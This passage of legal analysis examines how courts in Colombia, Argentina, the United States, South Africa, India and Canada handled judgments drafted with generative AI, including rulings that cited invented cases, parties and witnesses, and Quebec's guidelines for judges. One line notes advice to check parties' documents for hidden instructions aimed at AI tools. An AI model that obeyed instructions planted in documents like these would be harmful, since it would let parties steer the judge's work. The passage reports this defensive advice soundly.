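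The order of paragraphs in a document is weak evidence of the order of events, since introductions are often written last. In *Copiar y pegar*, an Argentine article comparing the Colombian ruling with the Chubut annulment, Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) objects that the timing test relies on the judge's own word, and any judge can claim to have decided first. He adds that the Colombian judge's openness about using ChatGPT is a sign of good faith but does not prove that the judge decided first.

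He is right about timing, but the Colombian ruling had better support than the judge's word. If one deletes the ChatGPT passage, the judgment still contains a thesis, the law, a precedent and an application to the facts. A reader can check that without knowing what the judge did first. The municipal judge had also ordered the same waiver already, so the outcome did not originate with the chatbot. (Giammalva Bonfigli reports that the first court had refused the claim, which makes ChatGPT's possible influence look greater than it was.)

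On this reading, the Court upheld a judgment whose human-written reasons were enough on their own. It did not have to decide whether a judgment is valid when the machine's text is the only reasoning on a decisive point.

The Court confirmed most of the lower ruling and improved it for the family by requiring the insurer to cover transport to all of the boy's medical care and to make sure that clinics knew about the waiver. It urged judges to follow twelve principles, including transparency, verification and human control. It also gave the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers the courts, four months to publish guidance on generative AI, and told it to circulate the ruling to every court in the country.

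In an explainer written for that purpose, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura lists four ways a judge can breach these duties: letting AI do reasoning that only a judge may do, concealing its use, failing to verify its output, and exposing personal data. It says that a decision made by an AI without a judge's assessment is invalid, but only that the wider risks to due process can compromise validity. A Colombian judge can therefore break the rules on AI and still issue a valid judgment, as the circuit judge did.

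### The line in the Esquel conviction

On 17 November 2023 someone broke a window of a flat in Esquel, a town in Chubut, and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. Police arrested Raúl Payalef. *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), a ruling by the local criminal appeal chamber (the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel), describes the case against him. An officer who watched footage from nearby security cameras said he recognised Payalef and his grey Renault Clio. A forensic expert compared the footage with photographs of Payalef, his clothes and his car, and found them very similar, though he lacked the material for a full comparison.

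Payalef's lawyer replied that his client had been working near another town that day, and three witnesses supported this. He argued that a resemblance proved little in a place where much of the population, like Payalef, is of Mapuche descent. He also challenged the validity of the evidence, saying that he had seen no formal record of how the police extracted the recordings and that the expert's report was dated after the day the defence had been told to attend the examination.

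On 4 June 2025 a judge sitting alone convicted Payalef of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Section IV of the judgment rejected both objections to the evidence. A line directly above its heading translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

Two months before the conviction, Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, adopted directives on the use of AI. Its *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025) allows judges and staff to use generative AI for tasks such as drafting and summarising, but trained professionals must review all output before it enters a case. Users must protect confidential data, for instance by removing names, and may not delegate judicial decisions to automatic systems. The directives do not expressly require a judge to record the use of AI in a ruling, and they do not mention nullity.

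### Why the appeal chamber annulled the conviction

Payalef appealed over the evidence and the sentence, without mentioning AI. The three appeal judges found the line when they read section IV to see how the trial judge had dealt with the objections. On 15 October 2025 they annulled the conviction of their own motion. They agreed on the result, but each wrote a separate opinion.

Judge Carina Estefanía, who voted first, listed the most defects. The trial judge had not said which tool he used or what he asked it to do, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning. He had signed the text with the chatbot's line still in it, which meant his supervision was poor or absent. Section IV contained the names of people involved in the trial, so he had apparently given them to the tool in breach of confidentiality. Section IV also settled whether the two most important pieces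 of evidence were valid, and she thought he had probably delegated that decision to the tool. The province's code of criminal procedure forbids judges to delegate judicial functions to subordinates and invalidates the resulting acts, and Estefanía applied the same idea to software.

Not all of these defects affect the conviction equally. Giving a witness's name to a private company may wrong the witness, but it does not weaken the reasons for the conviction. Estefanía also said that the use of AI in the ruling must be disclosed. The directives contain no such rule, so she derived this duty from the principles of transparency and supervision.

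Judge Martín Zacchino did not think the line was enough by itself to annul the decision, since the directives permit AI. He first considered whether a human assistant had written it, but the trial judge had none, and the neutral Spanish was typical of a chatbot. He then examined the wording. Re-editing a text can be harmless, but removing the citations hid the sources from the reader, and copying and pasting made it impossible to say how much of the text was the judge's. Zacchino could not tell whether the judge had used the tool to tidy up his own reasoning or the program had devised the legal solution. Although the decision might have had reasons, he voted to annul it for lack of them.

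Judge Hernán Dal Verme centred his opinion on this uncertainty. The trial judge might have wanted better prose, or he might have delegated the decision. "We cannot know", Dal Verme wrote, because the trial judge had not explained what he used the tool for. Dal Verme treated reasons of unknown origin as bare assertion, which the code does not accept as reasoning. He expressly left it to the province's highest court to decide whether the trial judge had made a forbidden delegation.

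The chamber never found that a machine had decided anything. One judge thought a machine probably had, and two thought nobody could tell. The chamber annulled the judgment because of this doubt and because it considered the trial judge to blame for it.

Dal Verme looked for a way to save the ruling. The judge had announced the verdict in court before writing the judgment, so Dal Verme checked whether the record of that announcement explained why the evidence was valid. It showed only that the judge had considered the two objections and found the evidence valid. A few sentences of spoken reasons might have been enough to save the ruling, at least for Dal Verme.

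The chamber ordered a new trial before a different judge, who could not impose a heavier sentence. It barred prosecutors from showing the camera footage at the second trial, which they had failed to play at the first. It also referred the trial judge's conduct to the province's highest court.

### Why the Superior Tribunal reversed

The chamber refused to let two prosecutors appeal, so they complained directly to the highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut. Five judges set the annulment aside in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, dated 13 March 2026. All five had taken part in adopting the AI directives the year before.

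They started from the law of nullity. Declaring a judgment null strips it of legal effect, and a court usually has to do the work again. Chubut's code allows this only if an irregularity affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. Under what the Tribunal calls the principle of *trascendencia*, the defect must have made a real difference. A breach of form is not enough, nor is conjecture or uncertainty about how a judge prepared a decision.

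The Tribunal then limited an appeal court's review to the judge's published reasons, which must be rational, sufficient and consistent. The judge's deliberation is secret by law, and the Tribunal counted reading, consulting colleagues and using technology as part of it. A judge must give reasons that others can verify but need not list the materials he used or discarded. The Tribunal thought that a duty to account for those materials would threaten his independence.

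The AI directives did not change this. A judge who ignores them breaches a duty of office, but they do not create new grounds of nullity or amend the code. The Tribunal held that a judge's use of a tool does not by itself show that the tool replaced his judgment or damaged the defence, and neither does the impossibility of retracing how he wrote the ruling. The appeal chamber should have accepted that the decision and its reasons were the trial judge's, and reviewed them.

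The Tribunal sent the case back to the chamber to be decided by different judges. It told them to decide the complaints Payalef had actually made, about the evidence and the sentence, and required them to follow its view of nullity and AI. It also reminded them of his right to have a higher court review his conviction.

### What the two Chubut courts disagreed about

Both courts relied on the right to a reasoned decision, but they meant different things by "reasons". The chamber wanted an account of how this judge had reached his conclusion. If that account might have come from a machine, an appeal court had nothing to review. The Tribunal wanted arguments that others can test, regardless of who or what first wrote them.

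The Tribunal has the stronger argument on whether Payalef could appeal effectively, because his lawyer did not need to know who wrote section IV to attack it. Zacchino had identified one weakness in a footnote: section IV described the video as having been presented and reproduced, although nobody had played it at the trial. Estefanía had noticed another at the end of section IV, where the judge wrote that he had accepted the evidence for the assessment in the following pages, which had supported his decision. This read as if he had weighed the evidence first and ruled on its validity later. Both defects are in the published reasons, so the new chamber could consider them without asking about ChatGPT.

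Some influences do not show in the reasons, however. Dal Verme asked whether the chatbot had access to Payalef's earlier convictions for property crimes, and whether they had skewed its analysis of the evidence. The trial judge also knew of an earlier conviction, at least by the time he set the sentence, and an appeal court could not have asked him how it affected his thinking. But the law offers some protection against a biased judge, because a party can ask him to step aside over a connection with the other side or earlier involvement in the dispute. The Corte Constitucional de Colombia observed that impartiality ought to extend to the tool as well, and that its bias may go unnoticed. A party cannot object to a chatbot if only the judge knows that he used one.

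The Tribunal's least convincing finding is that there was no harm. It did not examine section IV or discuss what would have happened to the conviction if the objections had succeeded. According to Dal Verme, the case against Payalef rested largely on the evidence declared valid in section IV. The Tribunal may have assumed that the pending appeal would correct any errors, which is reasonable for errors in the text. But a defendant who does not know what the judge asked the chatbot can hardly show what difference it made. Payalef had already met the same obstacle in section IV, where his objections were rejected because he had not shown how the irregularities harmed him.

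The Tribunal also did not address the provision Estefanía had relied on, which makes acts invalid if a judge delegates them to subordinates. A chatbot is not a subordinate in the ordinary sense, but if the provision covers chatbots, the code already contains a ground of nullity for delegation to a machine, and the only remaining difficulty is proving the delegation.

### Whether anyone can still prove rubber-stamping

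The Tribunal insisted that human control must be "real, critical and prior" to the ruling, but it is much less clear how a losing party could show that it was missing. In one passage, the Tribunal says that the use of a tool and the lack of a trail do not prove substitution "by themselves", which suggests that further evidence might. In another, it says that reviewing a judge's deliberation is in no way acceptable. Read strictly, this could exclude even a judge's admission that he had signed the ruling without reading it.

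Secrecy could also be read more narrowly, as protecting what a judge thought but not outward facts. Suppose a court's logs show that its drafting system produced a twenty-page judgment at 10:00 and the judge signed it at 10:01. The logs would show that the judge had no time to deliberate, without revealing anything he thought. The Tribunal did not have to decide whether such evidence would count. But it is hard to imagine a Chubut court now ordering a judge to testify about when he made up his mind, as Colombia's Constitutional Court did.

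Most litigants, then, are left with only the text of the judgment. In the debt claim from earlier sections, a borrower ordered to pay $10,000 can appeal if the judgment ignores his receipt. If the judgment says the receipt belongs to another loan, and the evidence could support that, he will probably lose the appeal even if the judge never looked at the receipt. The judgment would formally satisfy his right to reasons even though nobody had considered his argument.

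The evidence of rubber-stamping in Esquel is also weaker than it first appears. Giammalva Bonfigli concludes from the forgotten line that the judge exercised no critical control and did not even read the whole text he signed. The line supports only the second claim. "Re-edited" implies an earlier version of section IV, which the judge may have written himself. He may have read the new version carefully in the chat window and then pasted it in without looking at the top line. The false statement about the video is more worrying because the judge had presided over the trial and should have remembered that nobody played it, although judges also make that kind of mistake when they draft without a machine.

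### The cost of annulling on doubt

Suppose the judge did write section IV himself, with citations, and asked the chatbot only to shorten it. The same line would have appeared in the judgment, and there would still have been no record. Dal Verme's reasoning would still have led to a new trial, because it required only an unexplained use of AI on a point the judge had to decide. The witnesses would have had to testify again and the victims to wait, although nothing was wrong with the decision. The chamber never said that section IV reached the wrong legal conclusion, so its approach would have voided sound rulings along with bad ones.

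It would also have missed many of the bad ones. Estefanía acknowledged that without the line the chamber would never have discovered that the judge had used AI. Giammalva Bonfigli concludes that a test based on such traces detects carelessness rather than delegation.

One problem with the reversal is that it gives judges little reason to keep records of their AI use. If a judge documents every step, the losing side can use the record in an appeal, whereas AI use that leaves no trace carries no risk of nullity. The directives apply in both cases, but a breach is likely to be noticed only if it was documented.

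Giammalva Bonfigli wants to move the argument from authorship to whether someone can check that the judge supervised the work. Judges already sign drafts by their staff, which he considers acceptable because the setting allows such a check. Private use of a chatbot does not, so he would have judges log the tool, the questions and the answers, verify the content, declare that they adopt the reasoning as their own, tell the parties, and remove personal data before consulting an outside system. In a note added after the reversal, he argues that the Tribunal's ruling does not resolve the problem of verification.

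He concedes that such a declaration does not prove the control was effective and only establishes who is responsible if it was not. The log is the more useful part of the proposal. In Esquel, the appeal judges said they could not know whether the trial judge had pasted in his own draft for editing or had asked the chatbot to rule on the objections. A log would have shown which he did, but not how closely he read the result.

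Even without a log, the appeal chamber could have taken a course between annulling on doubt and ignoring the line. It could have read section IV with particular suspicion because of the line, much as the Massachusetts court in Cormier did with findings copied from a party. Zacchino feared that if the chamber ruled on the objections itself, it would be deciding them for the first time and Payalef would lose a level of review. But section IV contained an answer to each objection, and the chamber could have tested those answers against the trial record. It would have found the false statement about the video straight away. If that error undermined the ruling on the evidence, the chamber could have annulled the conviction for a defect in the published reasons, a ground the Tribunal accepts. Otherwise, Payalef's other complaints about the evidence and the sentence still needed a decision.

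## What happens when a signed ruling contains invented law or facts?

An appeal court that finds a non-existent precedent in a judgment can act on the error without knowing who or what wrote the passage, because the error is in the published reasons, which even the highest court of Chubut lets appeal judges examine. The appeal court must then decide whether a false citation undoes a ruling that may otherwise be right. In 2025 and 2026, courts in the United States, South Africa, India and Canada gave answers ranging from no effect to the view that the ruling had never been a decision.

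### The Mississippi restraining order

In 2025 Mississippi adopted House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, training and course content in public schools and universities. Teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued in June. On 20 July, District Judge Henry Wingate signed a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that stopped the state from enforcing the law.

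Parts of the order seemed to describe a different case. It listed 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the suit. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) names several of them, including the Mississippi Library Association and a Black student union. The order also listed two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. It attributed to the statute four phrases that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory", and said without evidence that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law. It cited declarations (written witness statements) from four people who do not appear in the record and who, the appeal court later wrote, "may not even exist".

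The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version, still dated 20 July. When the state asked him to restore the original and mark it as superseded, he refused and called the errors "clerical". He also ruled that the court had no obligation to explain them, according to *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI* (Smith, 2025). The corrected version still cited a nonexistent federal appeals decision, Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned that citation the same month.

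Wingate gave an explanation only after Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him in October. In a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the docket. He said chambers had posted this early draft by mistake, before the usual review and citation checks. He had removed the original so that nobody would cite it, he wrote, and the docket entry recorded the replacement. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning or the result.

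He also now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and his staff to print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases would have exposed the problem with the Cousins citation. Most of the other errors concerned the parties, the statute and the evidence, so catching them would depend on the second clerk comparing the draft with the file.

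Wingate did not say whether he had read the draft before it went out under his name. Either he read it and missed that it listed 11 plaintiffs who were not parties to the case, or he did not read it and his signature was no evidence of review. His letter also did not mention Cousins, which was in the corrected version he had issued.

### What the Fifth Circuit decided

In August 2025 Wingate replaced the emergency order with a preliminary injunction to block the law until final judgment. The state appealed this injunction, as Pittari (2025) reports in *Mississippi appeals injunction over enforcement of anti-DEI law to Fifth Circuit*. The invented plaintiffs and witnesses had appeared in the earlier emergency order.

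Ten days before the hearing, the appeals court's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether another judge should take over. Vance and Bose (2026), in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*, report that the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, admitted that the matter was serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one of the appeals judges asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. McDuff's approach would let the order stand unless someone showed that the software had influenced the result, whereas the judge's question put the burden on whoever wanted to keep the order.

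On 22 October 2026, in Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch, the three-judge panel vacated the injunction and directed the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Judge Jerry E. Smith, joined by Judge Kurt Engelhardt, wrote that Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". Robinson reports that the panel based its decision on the fabrications in the original restraining order, the non-existent case in its replacement, and misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. Misreading precedent is an ordinary reason to vacate an injunction, so the ruling does not establish that fabrications in one order are enough to undo a later one. The fabrications bear more directly on the reassignment, a power that the court calls extraordinary and rarely invoked. The panel found that the case met both of the circuit's tests for using it.

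The panel relied on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose. Smith suggested that the district court, or "being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. The remark reads as sarcasm, and nothing in Wingate's letter supports the idea that the software shaped his view of the law. The panel imposed no sanction. It did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, but it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read the statute and what law to apply.

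Judge Catharina Haynes agreed only with the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and sent the case back to a different judge. In her three-sentence concurrence, she asked that teachers remain free to teach students not to discriminate. All three judges therefore agreed to remove Wingate from the case, but only two endorsed the criticism of him and the instructions on the statute. The immediate harm fell on the plaintiffs, who had not caused the errors. The state can enforce the law against them unless the full court rehears the case or the new judge blocks the law again.

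Smith added in a footnote that the panel was "lucky" the state had attached the original order to a later motion, because Wingate had kept the order from public view. A judge who quietly replaces a defective order also removes evidence of how closely he reviewed it.

### A withdrawn opinion and a lawyer's draft

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey corrected a similar mistake himself. On 30 June 2025 his chambers released an opinion in In re CorMedix, a securities case, and on 22 July the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about apparent errors in it. Neals (2025) later explained to the same administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research, without permission and against the policies of his chambers and the school. He withdrew the opinion and issued another, with a footnote stating that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft". The footnote does not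 mention AI. He has since put in writing his oral ban on using generative AI to research or draft opinions, and has tightened his chambers' review of drafts.

His letter and Wingate's, dated a day apart, share several sentences almost word for word, including one about a draft that "should have never been docketed". Both accounts may be accurate, but the shared wording makes it harder to treat them as independent confirmation that such errors come from skipping review. Cousins remained in an order that Wingate's chambers had already corrected once, which suggests that errors can also get through review.

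In Shahid v. Esaam, which Georgia's Court of Appeals also decided on 30 June 2025, the invented law came from the winning side. A wife had asked a trial judge to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the case. The judge refused in an order prepared by the husband's lawyer, which relied on two non-existent cases. The appeals court vacated the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. It made no finding on how the false citations got into the order. By the logic of Anderson, a judge who signs the winner's draft makes its invented cases the court's own. This judge could have discovered that the cases did not exist by looking them up.

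### The Johannesburg school case

South African courts can appoint a practising lawyer as an acting judge. In December 2025 an acting judge in Johannesburg refused a divorced father's request to move his two children to a cheaper school and ordered him to keep them at their private school. The father sought leave to appeal, which suspended the order. In March 2026 the acting judge refused leave and put the order back into force. Five paragraphs of that second judgment cited "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", a case that does not exist.

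Legalbrief reports that the father's lawyers looked up the reference because they found it odd that a car manufacturer should feature in such a case. They found only a tax dispute involving Volkswagen. They eventually listed 11 discrepancies, which the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed. Some involved real cases with the wrong reference. In others, the acting judge had attributed one case's words to another. He had also recorded that the mother's junior lawyer supplied some of these references, although both sides agreed that she had not.

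Three judges heard the father's appeal and dismissed it on 31 July 2026. Wright (2026), writing for himself and one colleague in *FJL v TGO*, found the order correct because changing schools during the year would disrupt the children's education and the father was wealthy. He declined to "enter the lists about AI". The father's counsel had accepted that the errors did not make the order a nullity. She had good reason to, since his right to an urgent appeal required an order to appeal against.

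Judge Opperman agreed with the result but thought the court had to deal with the errors. "Names of non-existent cases are not law," she wrote, because others must be able to find the law and check it. South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right to have a dispute decided by the application of law, and she thought the father was entitled to have real law applied to his. She considered AI the most plausible source of Lubbe but did not find that the acting judge had used it, since he had not yet had a chance to explain and it would have been improper to ask him in private. If she could have concluded that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that the father's right was infringed. She decided the question again using real authorities, reached the same result, and referred the acting judge to the legal profession's regulator.

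Wright also assessed the facts for himself, so the father got a human decision on the merits either way. Opperman's opinion has the advantage of showing the father that the order is justified without the false authorities. Redoing the analysis was practical because the facts were on paper and the appeal court had the power to apply the legal test itself.

Courts can also intervene before a flawed ruling causes harm. In Molawa v Matjhabeng Local Municipality, South Africa's Labour Court halted disciplinary proceedings in which the chairperson had cited non-existent cases. According to LSSA's *Professional Affairs Newsletter* (2026), the court saw a potential for grave injustice if the proceedings continued.

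### India: from harmless error to no decision at all

*India's SC angry after junior judge cites fake AI-generated orders*, published by The News, describes an order by a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. A court-appointed lawyer had inspected a disputed property and written a report, to which the defendants objected. In August 2025 the judge rejected their objections, relying on four fake precedents.

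When the state's High Court asked for an explanation, the judge admitted using citations generated by an AI tool but said it was in good faith. In January 2026 the High Court still upheld the order. Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound* quotes Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari's view that fake citations do not invalidate an order "when the law stated in the order and its application is correct". The facts favoured that position because the law was settled and the report was only one piece of evidence, which the defendants could still challenge at trial through cross-examination.

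The Supreme Court of India was much less forgiving. In an interim order of 27 February 2026 in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), two judges declared that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct, not just an error in decision-making. They told the trial court not to proceed on the basis of the report for now, and invited the Attorney General and the Bar Council to address the wider problem.

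The same two judges explained the consequences on 2 July in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A company law tribunal in Mumbai had opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's bank loans. The tribunal cited six authorities in support of its ruling. The Supreme Court found that three did not exist. The other three were real judgments, but the tribunal's ruling attributed invented paragraphs to them and cited one under the wrong name. The bank said that its lawyers had cited none of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal repeated the whole list without noticing anything wrong.

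The Supreme Court called such a ruling "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the fake material affected the outcome. Courts must set it aside if even "an iota" of that material entered the decision-making. The judges compared invented precedents to a release of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands in Bhopal in 1984. They set aside both tribunals' rulings without expressing a view on the merits and asked for a fresh decision, preferably within two weeks.

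This rule is easy to apply, gives judges a strong reason to open every case they cite, and spares appeal judges from guessing what a tribunal would have done without the false material. But like the annulment in Esquel, it can undo a sound ruling. The appeal tribunal had relied on a clause in the guarantee itself, under which a merger did not end the company's liability, and had recorded that nobody denied the debt or the default. The bank may well win again, but its case restarted almost two years after its first victory, even though the bank says it cited nothing false.

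The Supreme Court of India formally set the rulings aside and ordered the parties to maintain the status quo. It therefore treated "no decision" as a ground on which a higher court must act, although the phrase taken literally would let anyone ignore the ruling without asking a court to remove it. The rule covers only false material that a judge relies on as precedent, and it does not mention invented parties or witnesses like those in Mississippi. The judges also said they were leaving proper uses of AI alone.

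### An arbitrator's invented authorities

In arbitration, the parties submit their dispute to a private decision-maker, and courts have little power to correct the decision-maker's mistakes of law. A party that loses because of invented precedents therefore has to argue that the procedure was flawed.

The Quebec Superior Court accepted such an argument in ARIHQ v. Santé Québec on 22 April 2026. A care provider and its association had claimed 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from a public health authority for services between 2019 and 2022. The health authority replied that the claim was out of time because the contract gave providers only 90 days to submit a dispute. After a half-day hearing, the sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim in August 2025. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the sources cited in his analysis were three non-existent court decisions, a fake academic article,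 a non-existent arbitral award and a real labour tribunal decision that did not support his point.

The care provider first argued that the award was contrary to public policy. The court rejected this because an error of law is not a ground for annulment, and added that the 90-day clause was valid anyway. But it annulled the award for a breach of procedure. Justice Sheehan inferred from the false authorities, on the balance of probabilities and without needing an expert, that Jeanniot had improperly delegated his decision-making. The parties had chosen him to decide and were entitled to his own reasons. The court also relied on the secrecy of deliberation, which is meant to ensure that an award reflects the arbitrator's own opinion. In Chubut, the same secrecy protected a judge's use of a chatbot from scrutiny.

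The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* reports a distinction between "minimal or peripheral" use, which a reasoned award may survive, and false authorities at the core of the reasoning. A court can also let an award stand if the breach could not reasonably have affected the outcome. In this case, the legal analysis had no support left once the court removed the false and irrelevant authorities.

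Jeanniot told the journal Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself, based on his own assessment of the facts and the contract. He said he asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities only afterwards, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning", and did not check them. If that is true, the court inferred too much, because authorities added after a conclusion cannot have produced it. The Colombian judge gave a similar account, but his judgment also contained reasoning that did not depend on the chatbot's text. The parties could not confirm from Jeanniot's award that he had done the legal analysis before searching for authorities.

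The court's decision not to use its power to keep the award is harder to explain, since it agreed with Jeanniot that the 90-day clause was valid. It may have decided this way because the clause's validity did not settle whether the care provider had missed the deadline. It may also have been protecting the parties' right to the arbitrator they had chosen, which they would lose through delegation even if the outcome was correct. The court gave the parties 60 days to appoint a new arbitrator.

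The outcome would probably matter more under English law. Mayer Brown expects that a party would have to show substantial injustice, meaning that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. In France, where only a natural person may serve as arbitrator, a party could seek annulment by showing that AI had in effect decided the case.

The firm describes ARIHQ as the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning. A year earlier, in LaPaglia v. Valve, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against a video game company asked a federal court in California to annul the award. He alleged that the arbitrator had left the drafting to AI, citing the award's style and statements with no basis in the record. If ARIHQ was the first, his petition had not succeeded by April 2026. Style is weak evidence of AI drafting because people can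 write like a chatbot, but anyone with a legal database can check within minutes whether a precedent exists.

### When a false citation is harmless

| Case | Error | Remedy | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch | Invented parties, evidence, statutory phrases and a precedent in earlier orders | Appeal court vacated the injunction and changed the judge | Grave errors and misread precedent |
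| In re CorMedix | Mistakes after an intern's ChatGPT research | Judge withdrew and replaced the opinion | Release of an unreviewed draft |
| Shahid v. Esaam | Two invented cases in a lawyer's draft | Appeal court vacated the order and sent the case back | Reliance on non-existent cases |
| F.J.L v T.G.O | One invented case, wrong references and misattributed quotations | Appeal court upheld the order | Order correct on the facts (majority) or under genuine law (Opperman) |
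| Andhra Pradesh property case | Four invented cases | High Court upheld the order; Supreme Court then barred reliance on the report for the time being | Law and its application correct (High Court); possible misconduct (Supreme Court) |
| Pooja Ramesh Singh | Three invented cases and three invented passages | Supreme Court set aside both rulings | Any fake precedent makes a ruling no decision |
| ARIHQ v. Santé Québec | Five invented authorities and one irrelevant one | Court annulled the award | Improper delegation |

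A court can strike out the false passage and ask whether what remains supports the result. In the debt claim, the judge might cite a nonexistent case for the rule that a borrower who says he has repaid must prove it. If the rule is sound, an appeal court can supply a genuine authority and leave the result alone. But if she cites an invented case for the proposition that a handwritten receipt never proves payment, she has no legal reason for disregarding the receipt, and her reasoning cannot support the order to pay $10,000. The Quebec award fails this test, while the Andhra Pradesh order passes if the High Court described the law correctly.

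Invented facts are harder to repair than invented law, which an appeal court can correct by looking up the real law. If the judge relied on a witness who never testified, the appeal court can uphold the ruling only if the real evidence is strong enough without that testimony. Where the outcome depends on whom to believe, the case usually has to go back to someone who can hear the witnesses.

Invented facts are also stronger evidence than invented law that the judge did not review the draft. Someone who knows the law well may write a correct rule and miss the false reference attached to it, but it is much harder to read a case file and then miss 11 extra plaintiffs. Wingate's errors are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping because the parties and the witness statements were in his own court's file. He presented the errors as less serious because they concerned unconfirmed information and left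 the legal reasoning intact.

Nobody can rerun a decision without the false material, so the result of a challenge often depends on who has to prove the material's effect. An English challenger to an award must show that the tribunal might well have decided differently. In Quebec, a court sets aside the award unless the breach could not reasonably have affected the outcome, and under the Indian rule the breach's effect is irrelevant. An appeal court that can decide the whole question itself, as Opperman did, has less need of such a presumption. Doing so gives the losing party a decision under real law and spares the winner a second trial. Where the court lacks that power, the Quebec approach is fairer to the losing party, who had no part in the false citation and cannot know what weight the arbitrator gave it.

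All of this depends on someone noticing the errors. In Mississippi, New Jersey and Johannesburg, lawyers for a party the court had ruled against found them. In Mumbai, the first appeal tribunal missed them. Opperman pointed out that when a lawyer cites an invented case, the opponent wants to discredit it, but no opponent scrutinizes a judge's own research before the ruling comes out. A borrower without a lawyer who is ordered to pay $10,000 may not know how to look up the case that the judge cited against his receipt.

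## What may a judge leave to the machine under court rules?

The errors in the Mississippi, Johannesburg and Mumbai rulings reached the parties because nobody checked the text in time. Courts and legislatures have tried to prevent such failures with rules on what a judge may ask software to do. These rules leave the decision to the judge, but they differ on whether software may summarise the file, polish the judge's own text or write reasons for a result the judge has chosen. Quebec's chief justices advise judges against machine-written reasons altogether. An advisory committee in New York accepts that judges may delegate drafting, and Spain has legislated on how a generated draft becomes a decision.

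### Quebec's rule against machine-written reasons

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a judgment of the Quebec Superior Court appeared to cite cases that do not exist. The judgment, in a commercial fraud case, was for more than $120 million, and the defendants are appealing, partly over the alleged fake Supreme Court precedents, according to National's *Where's the source for this?*. Nobody has established that the judge used AI, though some commentary, such as Lee's *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026), treats it as settled. La Presse's report still made Quebec's judges feel some urgency, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). The Superior Court had known for some time that its judges were interested in AI tools, and its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) acknowledges that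 by 2024 several were using them personally, without oversight.

On 31 August 2026, the heads of Quebec's four levels of court signed joint guidelines, published in French as the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. They apply to every judge from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal, and their central principle is that judging is an exclusively human act. The chief justices advise judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome, or draft any part of the analysis or the operative part. Judges must not use it when the purpose or effect is to formulate the reasons.

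The guidelines let a judge ask the software to correct, rephrase or translate text she has already written, but they expressly exclude draft judgments. Lee's reading, that a judge may use the software to polish reasons she has worked out for herself, conflicts with this exclusion. In the debt claim, even a Quebec judge who wrote every word of her reasons about the receipt should not ask a chatbot to fix the grammar. The exclusion seems to be more about confidentiality than delegation. No Quebec court has a secure, approved tool, and the chief justices advise judges not to give any AI tool their draft judgments, their notes on a pending case or legally protected information.

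Oddly, the guidelines are more generous about text the judge has not written. She may have software produce a strictly descriptive summary of a document or testimony and, after verifying all of it, base the descriptive part of her own text on it. So in principle, software may supply a first draft of the account of the evidence but may not correct the spelling in the judge's analysis. In practice, the confidentiality rules leave little to summarise. The chief justices also advise against submitting recordings to these tools for now, and want judges to check the parties' documents for hidden instructions to the software before submitting them.

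Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer interviewed in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), agrees that judges must not delegate their decisions. But he complains that the guidelines leave them nothing useful to delegate: "Take away notes, documents, and confidential information, and what remains?" He is largely right for now, and the chief justices say they do not encourage judges to adopt AI. A secure AI system for the courts would address much of his concern about confidentiality, but the ban on machine-written reasons would remain because it does not depend on where the data goes.

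### Looser guidance in Canada, England and the United States

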